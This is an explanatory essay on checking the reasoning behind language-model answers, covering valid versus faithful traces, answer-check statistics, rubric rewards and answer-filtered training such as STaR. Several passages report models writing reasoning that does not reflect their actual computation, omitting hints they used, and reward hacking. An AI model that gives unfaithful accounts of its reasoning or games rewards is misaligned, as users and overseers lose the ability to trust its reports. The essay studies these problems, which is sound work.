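# Verifying the reasoning in model outputs when only final answers can be checked

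## Answers, reasoning traces and what can be checked

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Such models solve multi-step problems more often when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. These steps make up the reasoning trace, also called a rationale or a chain of thought. The trace may be three lines long for a school arithmetic problem, while a reasoning model (one trained to write at length before it answers) can generate thousands of words for a hard problem. The final answer is the short part that the user wanted, such as a number, a letter on a multiple-choice test or a working piece of code. Some systems separate the trace from the answer mechanically. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a format that puts the reasoning between a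 pair of tags and the answer to a mathematics problem in a box, where a simple rule can find it.

A reasoning trace reads like an argument for the answer, and people often treat it as one. Much of the time, developers check only the answer, because that is the check they can practically do, and they infer or simply assume that the steps in the trace are sound.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

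An answer check compares only the final answer with a known label, value or outcome. The known answer is a label in an answer key for a multiple-choice question and a number for a computation. For code, developers write unit tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected result. Once the key or tests exist, a computer can apply them to thousands of answers without anyone rereading the problems.

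Checking steps takes far more work than checking final answers. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems with integer answers. They could grade the answers to the 1,319 test problems by exact string matching. They had no reliable program for checking the steps, so they recruited people to compare the model's solution with the problem and a reference solution, and to mark the first step with a major mistake. To evaluate a model this way, they used 200 problems it had answered correctly. Even for grade-school arithmetic, finding annotators with the right expertise cost so much up front that the team used only one dataset.

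Reasoning is harder to check than a final answer because a problem usually has one right answer but many acceptable routes to it, so no key can list the routes. A step in ordinary prose may also skip something or rely on an unstated assumption, and it takes someone who knows the subject to tell a harmless gap from an error. If the steps are written in a formal language, meaning a notation with exact rules, a program can decide whether each line follows from the earlier ones. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, recommend such mechanical checks wherever they exist: verifying the arithmetic, testing the constraints of a puzzle, running a proof checker, or replaying the tool calls of an agent (a model that acts through other software). Where none applies, they accept grading against a rubric but count it as weaker evidence.

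An answer check can miss a wrong method. Suppose a model is asked to reduce the fraction 16/64, and in its trace it cancels the 6 in each number to get 1/4. The answer matches the key, but the method is wrong because the 6 is a digit of each number, not a factor. A correct method is to divide the numerator and denominator by 16, since 64 is 4 × 16.

Mathematicians call this accident anomalous cancellation, and Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, study when it happens. For a two-digit numerator with digits *a* and *b*, over a denominator with digits *b* and *c*, cancelling the *b* gives the right result only if

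$$\frac{10a+b}{10b+c}=\frac{a}{c}.$$

There are 720 fractions with digits from 1 to 9, excluding the cases where all three digits are equal. The equation holds for only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. For 12/24, the rule gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. Checking the answers for many fractions would therefore quickly show that the method is wrong, but checking only 16/64 would not.

People can miss the error too. In the foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from a probability course for engineers. The lecturer, Haim Shapira, arrived at 16/64 and cancelled the sixes on the board, and no student commented for more than a minute.

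### Correct, valid, faithful, useful

People often conflate four properties when they discuss model reasoning. An answer is correct when it is the true answer to the problem. A trace is valid when its steps are correct and together justify the final answer. It is faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer, whether or not its steps are correct. It is useful when writing it helps the model reach correct answers, or when training on it improves another model.

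The cancelled sixes show that a solution can reach a correct final answer through an invalid trace. Such a solution is a false positive of the answer check. The reverse case, a valid trace that ends in a wrong answer, cannot occur under the definition, but it can appear to when the answer key is wrong. Nwadike and colleagues point to audits that traced shifts in benchmark scores to errors in the labels. It can also appear to occur when the step checker misses an invalid step.

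Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, found such a gap with iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems in which a program has access to every quantity and what it depends on. Their checker verifies that each step uses the right quantities and gets its arithmetic right, but not that the step combines those quantities correctly. One trace multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. The checker passed it as valid, although its answer was 22 and the correct answer was 20. On problems with 15 operations, all 20 traces that passed the checker but had wrong answers contained this flaw. These cases show a limitation of the checker and don't undermine the definition of a valid trace.

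A reasoning trace can be faithful but invalid, or valid but unfaithful. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, and writes that down, has produced a faithful trace of an invalid method. If the pupil instead copies 1/4 from a neighbour and writes "divide top and bottom by 16", the trace is valid but unfaithful. Something similar to the second case occurs in language models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model Claude added 36 and 59 using parallel paths, one of which approximated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a valid way to add the numbers but does not match the computation the researchers had observed.

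In the same research, the trace was faithful on a problem that needed the square root of 0.64. It included the step of taking the square root of 64, and the researchers found a representation of that step inside the model. When a problem needed the cosine of a large number, the trace sometimes reported a calculation that they could find no sign of inside the model. This second finding is a little less certain, because their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

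Inspection of this kind took hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words, so most research on faithfulness doesn't examine the model's internals. Nwadike and colleagues give the basic test, which is to change a step that should affect the answer and see whether the answer changes with it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats a trace as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through it, and as unfaithful when the prompt influences the answer directly, bypassing the trace.

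In a separate experiment, Anthropic planted such shortcuts by inserting hints to the answer into multiple-choice questions. It confirmed that the models used the hints, then searched the traces for any mention of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. These were 2025 models, and the questions were not hard enough to force them to rely on a trace. Drawing on work by Zaman and Srivastava, Nwadike and colleagues object that a hint may act through the trace even when the text omits it, so an omission does not prove that the model bypassed the trace.

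*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured faithfulness and correctness across several datasets and models and found no consistently clear association between them.

The soundness of written reasoning depends on its validity. A valid trace justifies its answer whatever happened inside the model, just as a proof holds however its author found it. Someone who understands the problem can judge validity from the text alone, but judging faithfulness requires evidence about the model.

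Whether a trace is useful is another separate question, and Puduppully and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence on it. They trained small models from scratch on iGSM problems, varying only the trace that came with each problem. Some models were trained on valid traces, and one was trained on answers alone. On problems of up to four operations, the answers-only model scored 100%, so valid traces could not improve accuracy there. On problems of 20 operations, it scored 18%, compared with 83% for a model trained on valid traces.

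Another model was trained on traces whose opening sentences had been scrambled into a block of randomly ordered tokens. It reproduced the scrambled block in its own output, and the checker rejected every trace it wrote. With the lightest scrambling, which destroyed about a fifth of the tokens, it still scored 84% on the 20-operation problems. The traces were therefore useful even though none was valid, but their later sentences remained well formed and may account for most of the benefit.

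Usefulness and faithfulness seem somewhat related. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform the task. It also cites evidence of models that keep generating steps long after the answer has settled, and such steps can be valid but contribute nothing.

### How traces enter training

Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on chosen examples. When the examples include traces, the model learns to imitate them. The developer supplies a problem *x* and a target text, the trace followed by the answer, with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss

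$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the target. The loss falls as the target text becomes more probable. Whether the text is true does not enter into it. If the target for 16/64 cancels the sixes, fine-tuning makes that move more likely on the next fraction that resembles it. The traces may come from people, from the model itself, or from a stronger model, in which case the stronger model is the teacher and the model in training is the student.

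In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a problem rather than from a target text. A scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with higher rewards more likely. An answer-only reward, also called an outcome reward, depends on the final answer and not on the trace. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest version, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

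DeepSeek used something very close to this for R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without any example traces. It added a format reward for placing the reasoning inside the tags, regardless of the reasoning's content. DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models, which are networks that learn to score outputs. It had observed that they are prone to reward hacking, where training produces outputs that score well without being good.

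Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a trace. Suppose one solution simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by dividing the top and bottom by 16, and another gets there by cancelling the sixes. An answer-only reward gives both solutions 1 and so reinforces both, while process supervision would mark the cancelling step as wrong. It also provides more information per attempt, because a single reward at the end of a long trace doesn't show which steps earned it. But it requires judging every step, which is the laborious check that answer-only rewards avoid.

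Developers combine these methods. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, describes how the full DeepSeek-R1 alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In such a pipeline, the next round of fine-tuning can train the model to imitate traces it produced when only its final answers were rewarded.

### Who relies on a trace

Someone who asks a model for medical or legal advice has no answer key, so they rely largely on the written reasoning to decide whether to believe the conclusion, and a bad argument can be fluent. Anthropic gives the example of a test question about which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity raises the risk of cancer. After a planted hint in favour of fish, the model writes a long argument for fish. A patient reading that argument might miss the error, which an examiner would catch by checking the answer key.

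A correct conclusion can still do harm if the reasons given for it are wrong, because people reuse reasons. For example, a tenant might be told, correctly, that an eviction notice is void, but on the basis of a statute that does not apply. If the tenant relies on that statute in court, they may lose the argument.

Developers read traces to find out where a system goes wrong, because a benchmark score shows how often a model failed but little about why. They can miss an invalid step behind a correct answer because no failure prompts them to look for it. In an agent, as Nwadike and colleagues point out, one incorrect intermediate step can spoil later actions even if the final answer is right. Debugging also requires faithful traces, because a valid trace that does not reflect the computation can send a developer looking in the wrong place.

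Later training runs also depend on traces, usually without anyone reading them first. Uesato and colleagues describe the difficulty for someone assembling worked solutions for students, and it applies equally to a training set. Checking answers removes traces that end in a wrong answer, but not invalid traces that end in the right one. A trace that simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the sixes would enter the training data with the same mark as one that divides the top and bottom by 16.

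## What a correct answer says about the reasoning behind it

An invalid trace can pass an answer check, as the one that cancelled the sixes did. How strongly a pass suggests that a trace is valid depends on how often invalid traces pass, how often valid traces pass, and how common valid traces are overall.

### The answer check as evidence

Among the traces that a model writes for a given kind of problem, let *p* be the share that are valid, *a* the chance that a valid trace ends in the right answer according to the key, and *b* the same chance for an invalid trace. With a perfect key, *a* would be 1 by the definition of a valid trace, but keys for hard material are far from perfect. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-level questions, and judged the official answer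 to be wrong or unphysical in 16 of them.

Out of 1,000 traces, 1,000*p* are valid, and 1,000*pa* of those pass the check. Another 1,000(1 − *p*) are invalid, and 1,000(1 − *p*)*b* of those pass too. The share of valid traces among all those that pass is therefore

$$P(\text{valid}\mid\text{correct})=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to use with odds. Before the check, the odds that a trace is valid are *p* to (1 − *p*). A pass multiplies them by *a*/*b*. If invalid traces pass as often as valid ones, that ratio is 1 and the check provides no information about the reasoning.

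Three cases, with values chosen for illustration, show how much the result can vary.

| Case | *p* | *a* | *b* | P(valid given correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-option quiz | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Open numerical answer | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Hard problem | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In the quiz, 475 of the 500 valid traces pass. So do 125 of the 500 invalid ones, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. About one in five passing traces is invalid. If the quiz asks for a number instead of a letter, only 10 invalid traces pass. On the hard problem, a valid trace is nine times as likely to pass as an invalid one, but invalid traces are nine times as common, so a trace with the right answer is equally likely to be valid or invalid.

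A right answer to a yes/no question is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than one on the quiz, since a coin toss gives *b* = 0.5. *CHAMP* (2024), a dataset of competition mathematics, noted that wrong reasoning reached right answers especially often on such questions. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) counted 21 right answers with wrong solutions, 5% of the total, and explained that some of its questions ask whether something is possible, so a model can correctly answer "No" for a bad reason.

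### Two bits against a dozen claims

The quiz also has a limit that no improvement in the model can remove. A label on a four-option question picks one of four options, so it carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. If the rationale makes twelve separate claims, each of which can be true or false, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations. Specifying which one holds can take 12 bits, so the label can't certify all twelve claims.

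Suppose a rationale for a pharmacology question makes twelve claims, each independently 95% likely to be true, and the answer depends on only one of them. The chance that all twelve are true is 0.95¹², or 54%. Even if a correct answer proved that one claim, the chance would rise only to 0.95¹¹, or 57%. The other eleven might concern doses or side effects that the reader goes on to use, and checking the final answer does not test them.

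A correct answer is stronger evidence for the reasoning behind it when the answer depends on more of the trace and when an error could have led to many different wrong answers. In a long multiplication, every intermediate digit feeds into the product, so a slip almost anywhere changes the result. A correct ten-digit product is therefore strong evidence that the working is correct.

### How often invalid traces pass in practice

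Data from Yeadon and colleagues suggest that *b* is not always tiny when a question has an open answer. They collected 237 step-numbered solutions to 79 of the physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Where the official answer was wrong, the team used a corrected one.

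Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 24 had a right answer and at least one error, and 83 had a wrong answer. That gives *p* = 0.55, *a* = 1 and *b* = 24/107 = 0.22. The probability of a valid trace given a right answer is 130/154, or 0.84. The questions were not multiple choice, but *b* was nearly as high as the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

Most of the 24 errors had no effect on the answer. Eight occurred in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven in side remarks, and seven in calculations where the slip did not change the conclusion. Only two undermined the argument. One of these was in a response to a question that asked, in part, whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when a violinist fits a mute to the bridge. The model argued about an amplitude instead, but its answer, "down", was right because the added mass also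 lowers the frequency.

If only errors that undermine the argument count, *b* drops to 2/85, or 0.02, and the probability rises to 0.99. So the same solutions give a *b* close to that of the quiz or equal to that of the open numerical answer, depending on how strictly one reads "valid". Under the strict reading, which requires every step to be correct, the probability is 0.84. That figure is imprecise because the physicists and the models agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error.

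A right answer can even provide no evidence that the reasoning was sound. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for shortcuts in 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition and research-level problems. They counted it as a shortcut when a model guessed, searched or recalled a formula at the step the problem was meant to test. Claude Opus 4.7 took shortcuts in 20.9% of all its solutions and in 21.2% of those with right answers. For Qwen3.7-Max the figures were 17.7% and 17.8%. Both models reached right answers slightly more often with shortcuts than without them, so keeping only the right answers did not reduce the share of shortcuts. It did reduce the share for the much weaker GPT-4.1, which took shortcuts in 60% of all solutions and 44% of correct ones.

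A shortcut can be valid, so these rates are not false-positive rates in the sense used here. In one case that Ren and colleagues describe, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated the sixth root, tested the numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. They count this as a shortcut because it replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so a matching product proves the answer correct. Their rates also come from a panel of model judges that agreed with human experts on about 75% of solutions and missed more shortcuts than it wrongly reported.

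Flawed reasoning behind correct answers is more common on harder problems in all of these datasets. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. *ProcessBench* (2024) found the same trend. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimated that false positives made up under 5% of right answers on easy competition problems and 30% on the hardest. Part of this increase follows from the formula even if *b* stays constant. With *b* at 0.22 and *a* at 1, the result falls from 0.84 to 0.34 when only one trace in ten is valid.

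Some of the lowest rates of correct reasoning behind correct answers come from olympiad problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues. In it, a correct final answer came with a fully correct solution 12.5% of the time for OpenAI's o1 and never for DeepSeek R1, both now old models.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse if one success is enough. An invalid method that reaches the right answer 2% of the time (*b* = 0.02) has a 99% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of reaching it at least once in 256 independent tries. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that false positives are especially likely to inflate scores that count any success among many samples.

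### Fresh variants of a problem

Changing the numbers in the problem and asking again gives more evidence about the reasoning than a single answer check. Each pass multiplies the odds that the reasoning is sound by *a*/*b*, provided that the passes are independent. On the hard problem, that ratio is 9 and the odds start at 1 to 9, so the probability that the reasoning is sound is 0.5 after one pass, 0.9 after two and 0.99 after three. But a sound method must also pass every time, and with *a* = 0.9 it passes all three checks only 73% of the time.

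In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) built such a test from three American mathematics competitions. They replaced constants with variables, generated up to five versions of each problem, and gave credit under their strict score only if a model solved every version. Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, a small model, scored 36.9% on the original problems of the 2023 AMC contest and 2.0% under the strict score. The strict score overstates the decline, because a model that solves each version 80% of the time, independently, solves all five only 33% of the time. The drop from 36.9% to the model's average of 22.7% across individual versions is better evidence that some of its right answers came from having seen the public originals. Larger models of 2025 lost much less. DeepSeek-R1 went from 100% to an average of 99.2%, with a strict score of 96.4%.

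The weak point of the argument is its assumption that the checks are independent. If an invalid method that works on one version works on every version, its chance of passing three checks is 0.1, the same as its chance of passing one. The probability that the method is valid is then 0.45 after three passes, slightly lower than after one, because valid methods sometimes fail. Even if only one invalid method in a hundred works on every version, three passes give a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.99.

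VAR-MATH itself contains a problem of this kind. The task is to find the acute angle between lines with slopes 2 and 1/3, which is 45 degrees. The template changes both slopes but keeps the angle at 45 degrees, so a model that has memorized "45" from the original contest passes every version without using the slopes.

Changing the structure of the problem catches more. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives two new versions of each of 279 difficult problems, one with a simple change and one with a structural change. The original method still solves the first but not the second, which is worded almost identically to the original. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the structural version, the three speak in a set order and each must sit next to the previous speaker,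 which makes the probability 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. OpenAI's o1-mini, another early model, scored 94% on the originals, 95% on the simple changes and 78% on the structural ones. Some of that drop came from the problems being harder, but Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% to remembered methods that no longer applied.

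Merely rewording a problem now adds little evidence about how a model solved it. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B three paraphrases of each problem, with 16 attempts at each paraphrase. Before post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow initial training), the model solved at least one paraphrase for 53% of problems and all three for 26%. Afterwards, the figures were 89% and 84%. If a model that solves one wording nearly always solves the others, testing a second wording does little to distinguish sound methods from shortcuts.

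Even a well-made set of variants tests the model's method, not the written trace. The model writes a new trace for each variant, and the *p* in the calculation becomes the chance that the model has a sound way of solving problems of this kind. Its trace for the original problem may still contain a false side remark or describe a method it did not use. In the extreme case, the model that Puduppully and colleagues trained on scrambled traces solved most of its problems without writing a single valid trace.

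### Six ways to be right by accident

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (October 2025) gives the most detailed account of the reasoning errors behind false positives. Mang, Chen and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning with a reward based only on the final answer, then sampled four answers to each of 170 questions from four mathematics benchmarks. An automated pass proposed categories of error, and four human annotators reviewed the solutions. They dropped five problems, one because it needed a missing diagram and four because they could not judge the solutions with confidence.

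The model gave 403 right answers, and the annotators found flawed reasoning, of six kinds, behind 152 of them (38%). If all its wrong answers came from invalid traces, then *b*, the chance that an invalid trace still gives a right answer, was a little over a third. Blind guessing on a four-option quiz would be right 25% of the time.

| Kind of false positive | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0; the solution happens to be *x* = 2 |
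| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Tests *n* = 1, 2, 3, sees that *n*² + *n* is even, and concludes that it always is |
| Miracle steps | 21 | After several confused steps, writes the correct *x* = 1003 with no derivation |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral; the largest one happens to be |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value |

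These flaws vary widely in seriousness. The largest group consists of omissions that many teachers would let pass. Yeadon and colleagues would not have counted a missing justification as an error, which probably explains some of the gap between 38% here and 16% in their physics solutions. In the most serious cases, the answer is right purely by accident. One model calculated a probability as 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 for both fractions.

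New variants would reveal that coincidence almost at once. They would not reveal the sign error, because taking the absolute value removes the sign whatever the numbers are. They would reveal the careless division only if zero were a solution to at least one of them.

Some false positives contain a miracle step, a jump to the correct answer that the preceding work doesn't support. In one solution, the model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get *x* = −827, and on the next line wrote *x* = 73, which was correct. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model had already learned the answer from its training data. To test this, they made it answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of false positive.

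Lucky guessing can't explain rates like these. Answers to the AIME, one of the four contests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time, while the lowest rate on any of the four benchmarks was 33%. The problems also weren't easy enough for the model to solve without written reasoning, since it solved fewer than 20% of the hardest ones in a single attempt even with a written trace. Memorization is probably part of the explanation, though Mang and colleagues call the link a correlation and say the model may also use cues in the question to narrow down the candidates. The gap between 83% and 63% may depend on a handful of cases, because the annotated sample contained only 21 miracle steps.

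Stronger models also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. Four leading models of the time made one attempt at each of 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. People then judged the solutions. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. On one geometry question, all four overlooked that the points on a line could come in a different order. The questions were chosen because the small model had reasoned badly on them, so the rates don't apply to ordinary questions, and newer models have since superseded all four. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, because its solutions were so terse that the annotators had trouble following the steps.

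### Rewarding the working

The rest of the study involved tens of thousands of solutions, too many for people to read, so Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. They compared its judgments with human labels on solutions from the answer-trained model and from a second model described below. It flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed, but also 93 of the 555 that people considered sound. Nearly a quarter of the solutions it flagged were therefore ones that people considered sound, so scores that rely on it tend to be too low.

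They tried to fix this by rewarding the working as well as the answer. Gemini first wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem. The schemes targeted the six kinds of flaw, for instance by giving points for checking that a divisor is not zero. They also had to accept any valid method. Problems where Gemini's answer differed from the answer key were left out. Gemini then marked a range of solutions against the schemes, and a copy of Qwen3-4B was trained to predict those marks. The predicted mark, divided by 10, replaced the answer-only reward in an otherwise identical training run.

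The predicted mark was a useful but imperfect signal of whether the reasoning was sound. Among right answers, 98% of those that received 0 out of 10 had flawed reasoning, compared with 18% of those that received full marks.

The effect, as measured by Gemini, was large. The share of 2024 AIME problems with at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts rose from 58% with answer-only training to 84% with rubrics. The share with at least one solution that Gemini accepted as sound rose from 27% to 63%. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

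The improvement is smaller when people judge the solutions. They found flaws in 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 right answers, compared with 152 of the answer-trained model's 403. Sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, but the number of flawed ones barely changed, so the flawed share of right answers fell only from 38% to 33%. One reason for the contrast is that the count of miracle steps left out any solution to which Gemini had given full marks. Gemini also wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks and judged the outcome, and Mang and colleagues concede that they can't separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of a strong teacher. The human comparison deserves more weight, and it is much better evidence that rubric rewards increase the number of sound solutions than that they make a right answer trustworthy.

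A single mark for a whole solution rewards its bad steps along with its good ones. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that 18% of the steps in responses with correct answers were wrong, and half of the steps in responses with wrong answers were correct. Its method splits the rubric so that each step gets its own reward.

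## Keeping the teacher rationales that reach the right answer

Grading the reasoning costs too much for most training sets, so developers usually select examples by checking only the final answers. A model writes several traces for each question, a program discards those whose final answers don't match the label, and the developer fine-tunes a student on the remaining traces. The improved student can then write the next batch of traces. This method is answer filtering, also called rejection sampling.

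The filter does not improve the traces it selects. For a given question, the share of kept traces that are valid is the probability that a trace is valid given that its answer is right, and drawing more samples does not raise it. Extra samples do add more questions to the training set, but the teacher can only get some of these right by luck, and every trace kept for those is invalid.

### A model trained on its own right answers

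The loop goes back to Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples with rationales. Each round had four steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, then writes a rationale and an answer.
2. A program keeps the rationale if the answer matches the label.
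3. The team fine-tunes the original GPT-J on everything kept. Going back to the original each time reduces overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely.
4. The fine-tuned model starts the next round, until accuracy stops rising.

The quantity that this loop tries to increase is the expected number of right answers,

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[R_1+R_2+\dots+R_n\right],$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if the model's answer to question *i* matches the label and 0 otherwise. Its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters, is

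$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i\,\nabla\log P(r_i,a_i\mid q_i)\right],$$

where $P(r_i,a_i\mid q_i)$ is the probability that the model responds to question $q_i$ with the rationale $r_i$ and the answer $a_i$.

Rationales that reach a wrong answer contribute nothing to the gradient, which has the same effect as filtering them out. When the answer is right, training makes every token of the rationale more probable, even if the reasoning is unsound. STaR only approximates this gradient, because it takes the model's single most probable output for each question and trains on the same batch several times. Filtering and fine-tuning are therefore a rough form of reinforcement learning in which the reward depends only on the final answer.

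On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, GPT-J scored 5.8% after fine-tuning on answers alone and 10.1% with STaR, although the filter had kept rationales for only 25% of the training questions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, it scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone and 68.8% with STaR.

Zelikman and colleagues assumed that rationales leading to right answers are better than those leading to wrong ones, but they acknowledged where that assumption weakens. Guessing gets a fifth of CommonsenseQA right, and simple word associations get about 30%. Every bad rationale they list from that dataset led to a right answer. In one common pattern, the model wrote that the answer must have some property, asserted that its chosen option had it, and gave no further reasoning. They warned that tasks where guessing often succeeds, such as yes/no decisions, "yield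 many poor rationales", and they left open how to filter those out.

Sampling more randomly to reach harder questions produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the students trained on them did worse. In arithmetic, the model's written steps became meaningless and it stopped improving, even though getting the right answer by luck is much rarer there than on a five-option quiz.

Zelikman and colleagues assessed rationale quality only with a small preference test. Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales by how well each seemed to justify its answer. They were 30% more likely to rank STaR's rationales above the untrained model's, and 74% more likely to prefer them to rationales that people had written. Zelikman and colleagues took the second result as a sign of how hard it is to get good rationales from people, not as evidence of human-level reasoning. The test measured how convincing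 the rationales were, and nobody checked whether the individual steps were correct.

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) ran a similar loop on a decision with only two outcomes. Their model reasoned about two responses and then named the better one, and they kept the rationale if the verdict matched the dataset's label. After training on the kept rationales, the model's accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% before training. Another method, which also used the rationales behind wrong verdicts as examples to avoid, reached 73.9%. These results fit the warning about yes/no decisions, though they did not test that explanation.

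### Writing towards a known answer

Filtering leaves the student with no rationales for questions the teacher always gets wrong, and those may be the questions it most needs to learn from. STaR addressed this with rationalization, which showed the model the right answer to each failed question as a hint and asked for a rationale leading to it. STaR then removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had worked the answer out unaided. Rationalization sped up learning considerably in arithmetic, where accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

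The writer already has the answer here and only needs to copy it, so invalid traces pass the answer check at nearly the same rate as valid ones. A pass is therefore almost no evidence that the reasoning is valid.

Take an invented question. A shop sells pens for £3 and notebooks for £5, and Ana buys eight items for £30. How many notebooks does she buy? A model that has to find the answer might write:

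> If all eight items were pens, they would cost £24. The bill is £6 higher, and each notebook adds £2, so Ana bought three notebooks.

A model that already knows the answer is three might write:

> Ana spent £30 on eight items, which is £3.75 each. Rounding down gives the number of notebooks, so she bought three.

Both traces pass the check. If the bill were £34, the method in the derived trace would correctly give five notebooks, while rounding down would give four.

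A more careful writer could justify the answer without a false step by noting that three notebooks cost £15 and the remaining £15 buys five pens, which makes eight items. This trace is valid because only one combination fits. But it starts from the number three, and a student that imitates it on a new question won't have such a number to start from.

Training on traces written this way can make a student model much worse. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B write traces for the same 935 mathematics problems twice, once given only the problem and once also given the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only traces with right answers and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on unaided traces scored 95.1% on MATH-500,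 a set of 500 competition problems, about the same as the original model's 95.2%. The copy trained on answer-aware traces scored 78.9%. On the harder AIME problems, the gap was 27 points.

Most of the harm came from asking the model to reach the answer. When the model could see the answer but had a more neutral instruction, students trained on its rationales scored about 94%. When the instruction was to derive the solution first and reveal the answer only at the end, students scored 90.7%.

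The answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of the answer-aware traces and 27% of the unaided ones. Lee and colleagues trained a student on only these early-answer traces, and it scored 64.2%. They then deleted the line that first gave the answer from each trace, typically 1.4% of the text, and a new student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8%. They measured accuracy and the position of the answer but not whether the steps were correct, so the experiment can't distinguish false justifications from valid ones that start from the answer.

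Lee and colleagues' closest copy of STaR's recipe, which used the hint only on problems that the model had failed, still lowered the score by 4.0 points. In the original STaR work, rationalization had raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA and from 10.1% to 10.7% on GSM8K. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because CommonsenseQA is multiple choice, and Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice tests, where the model selects an option and needs little derivation. On GSM8K, rationalization supplied rationales for only 0.5% of the training questions, too few to show much about whether it helps.

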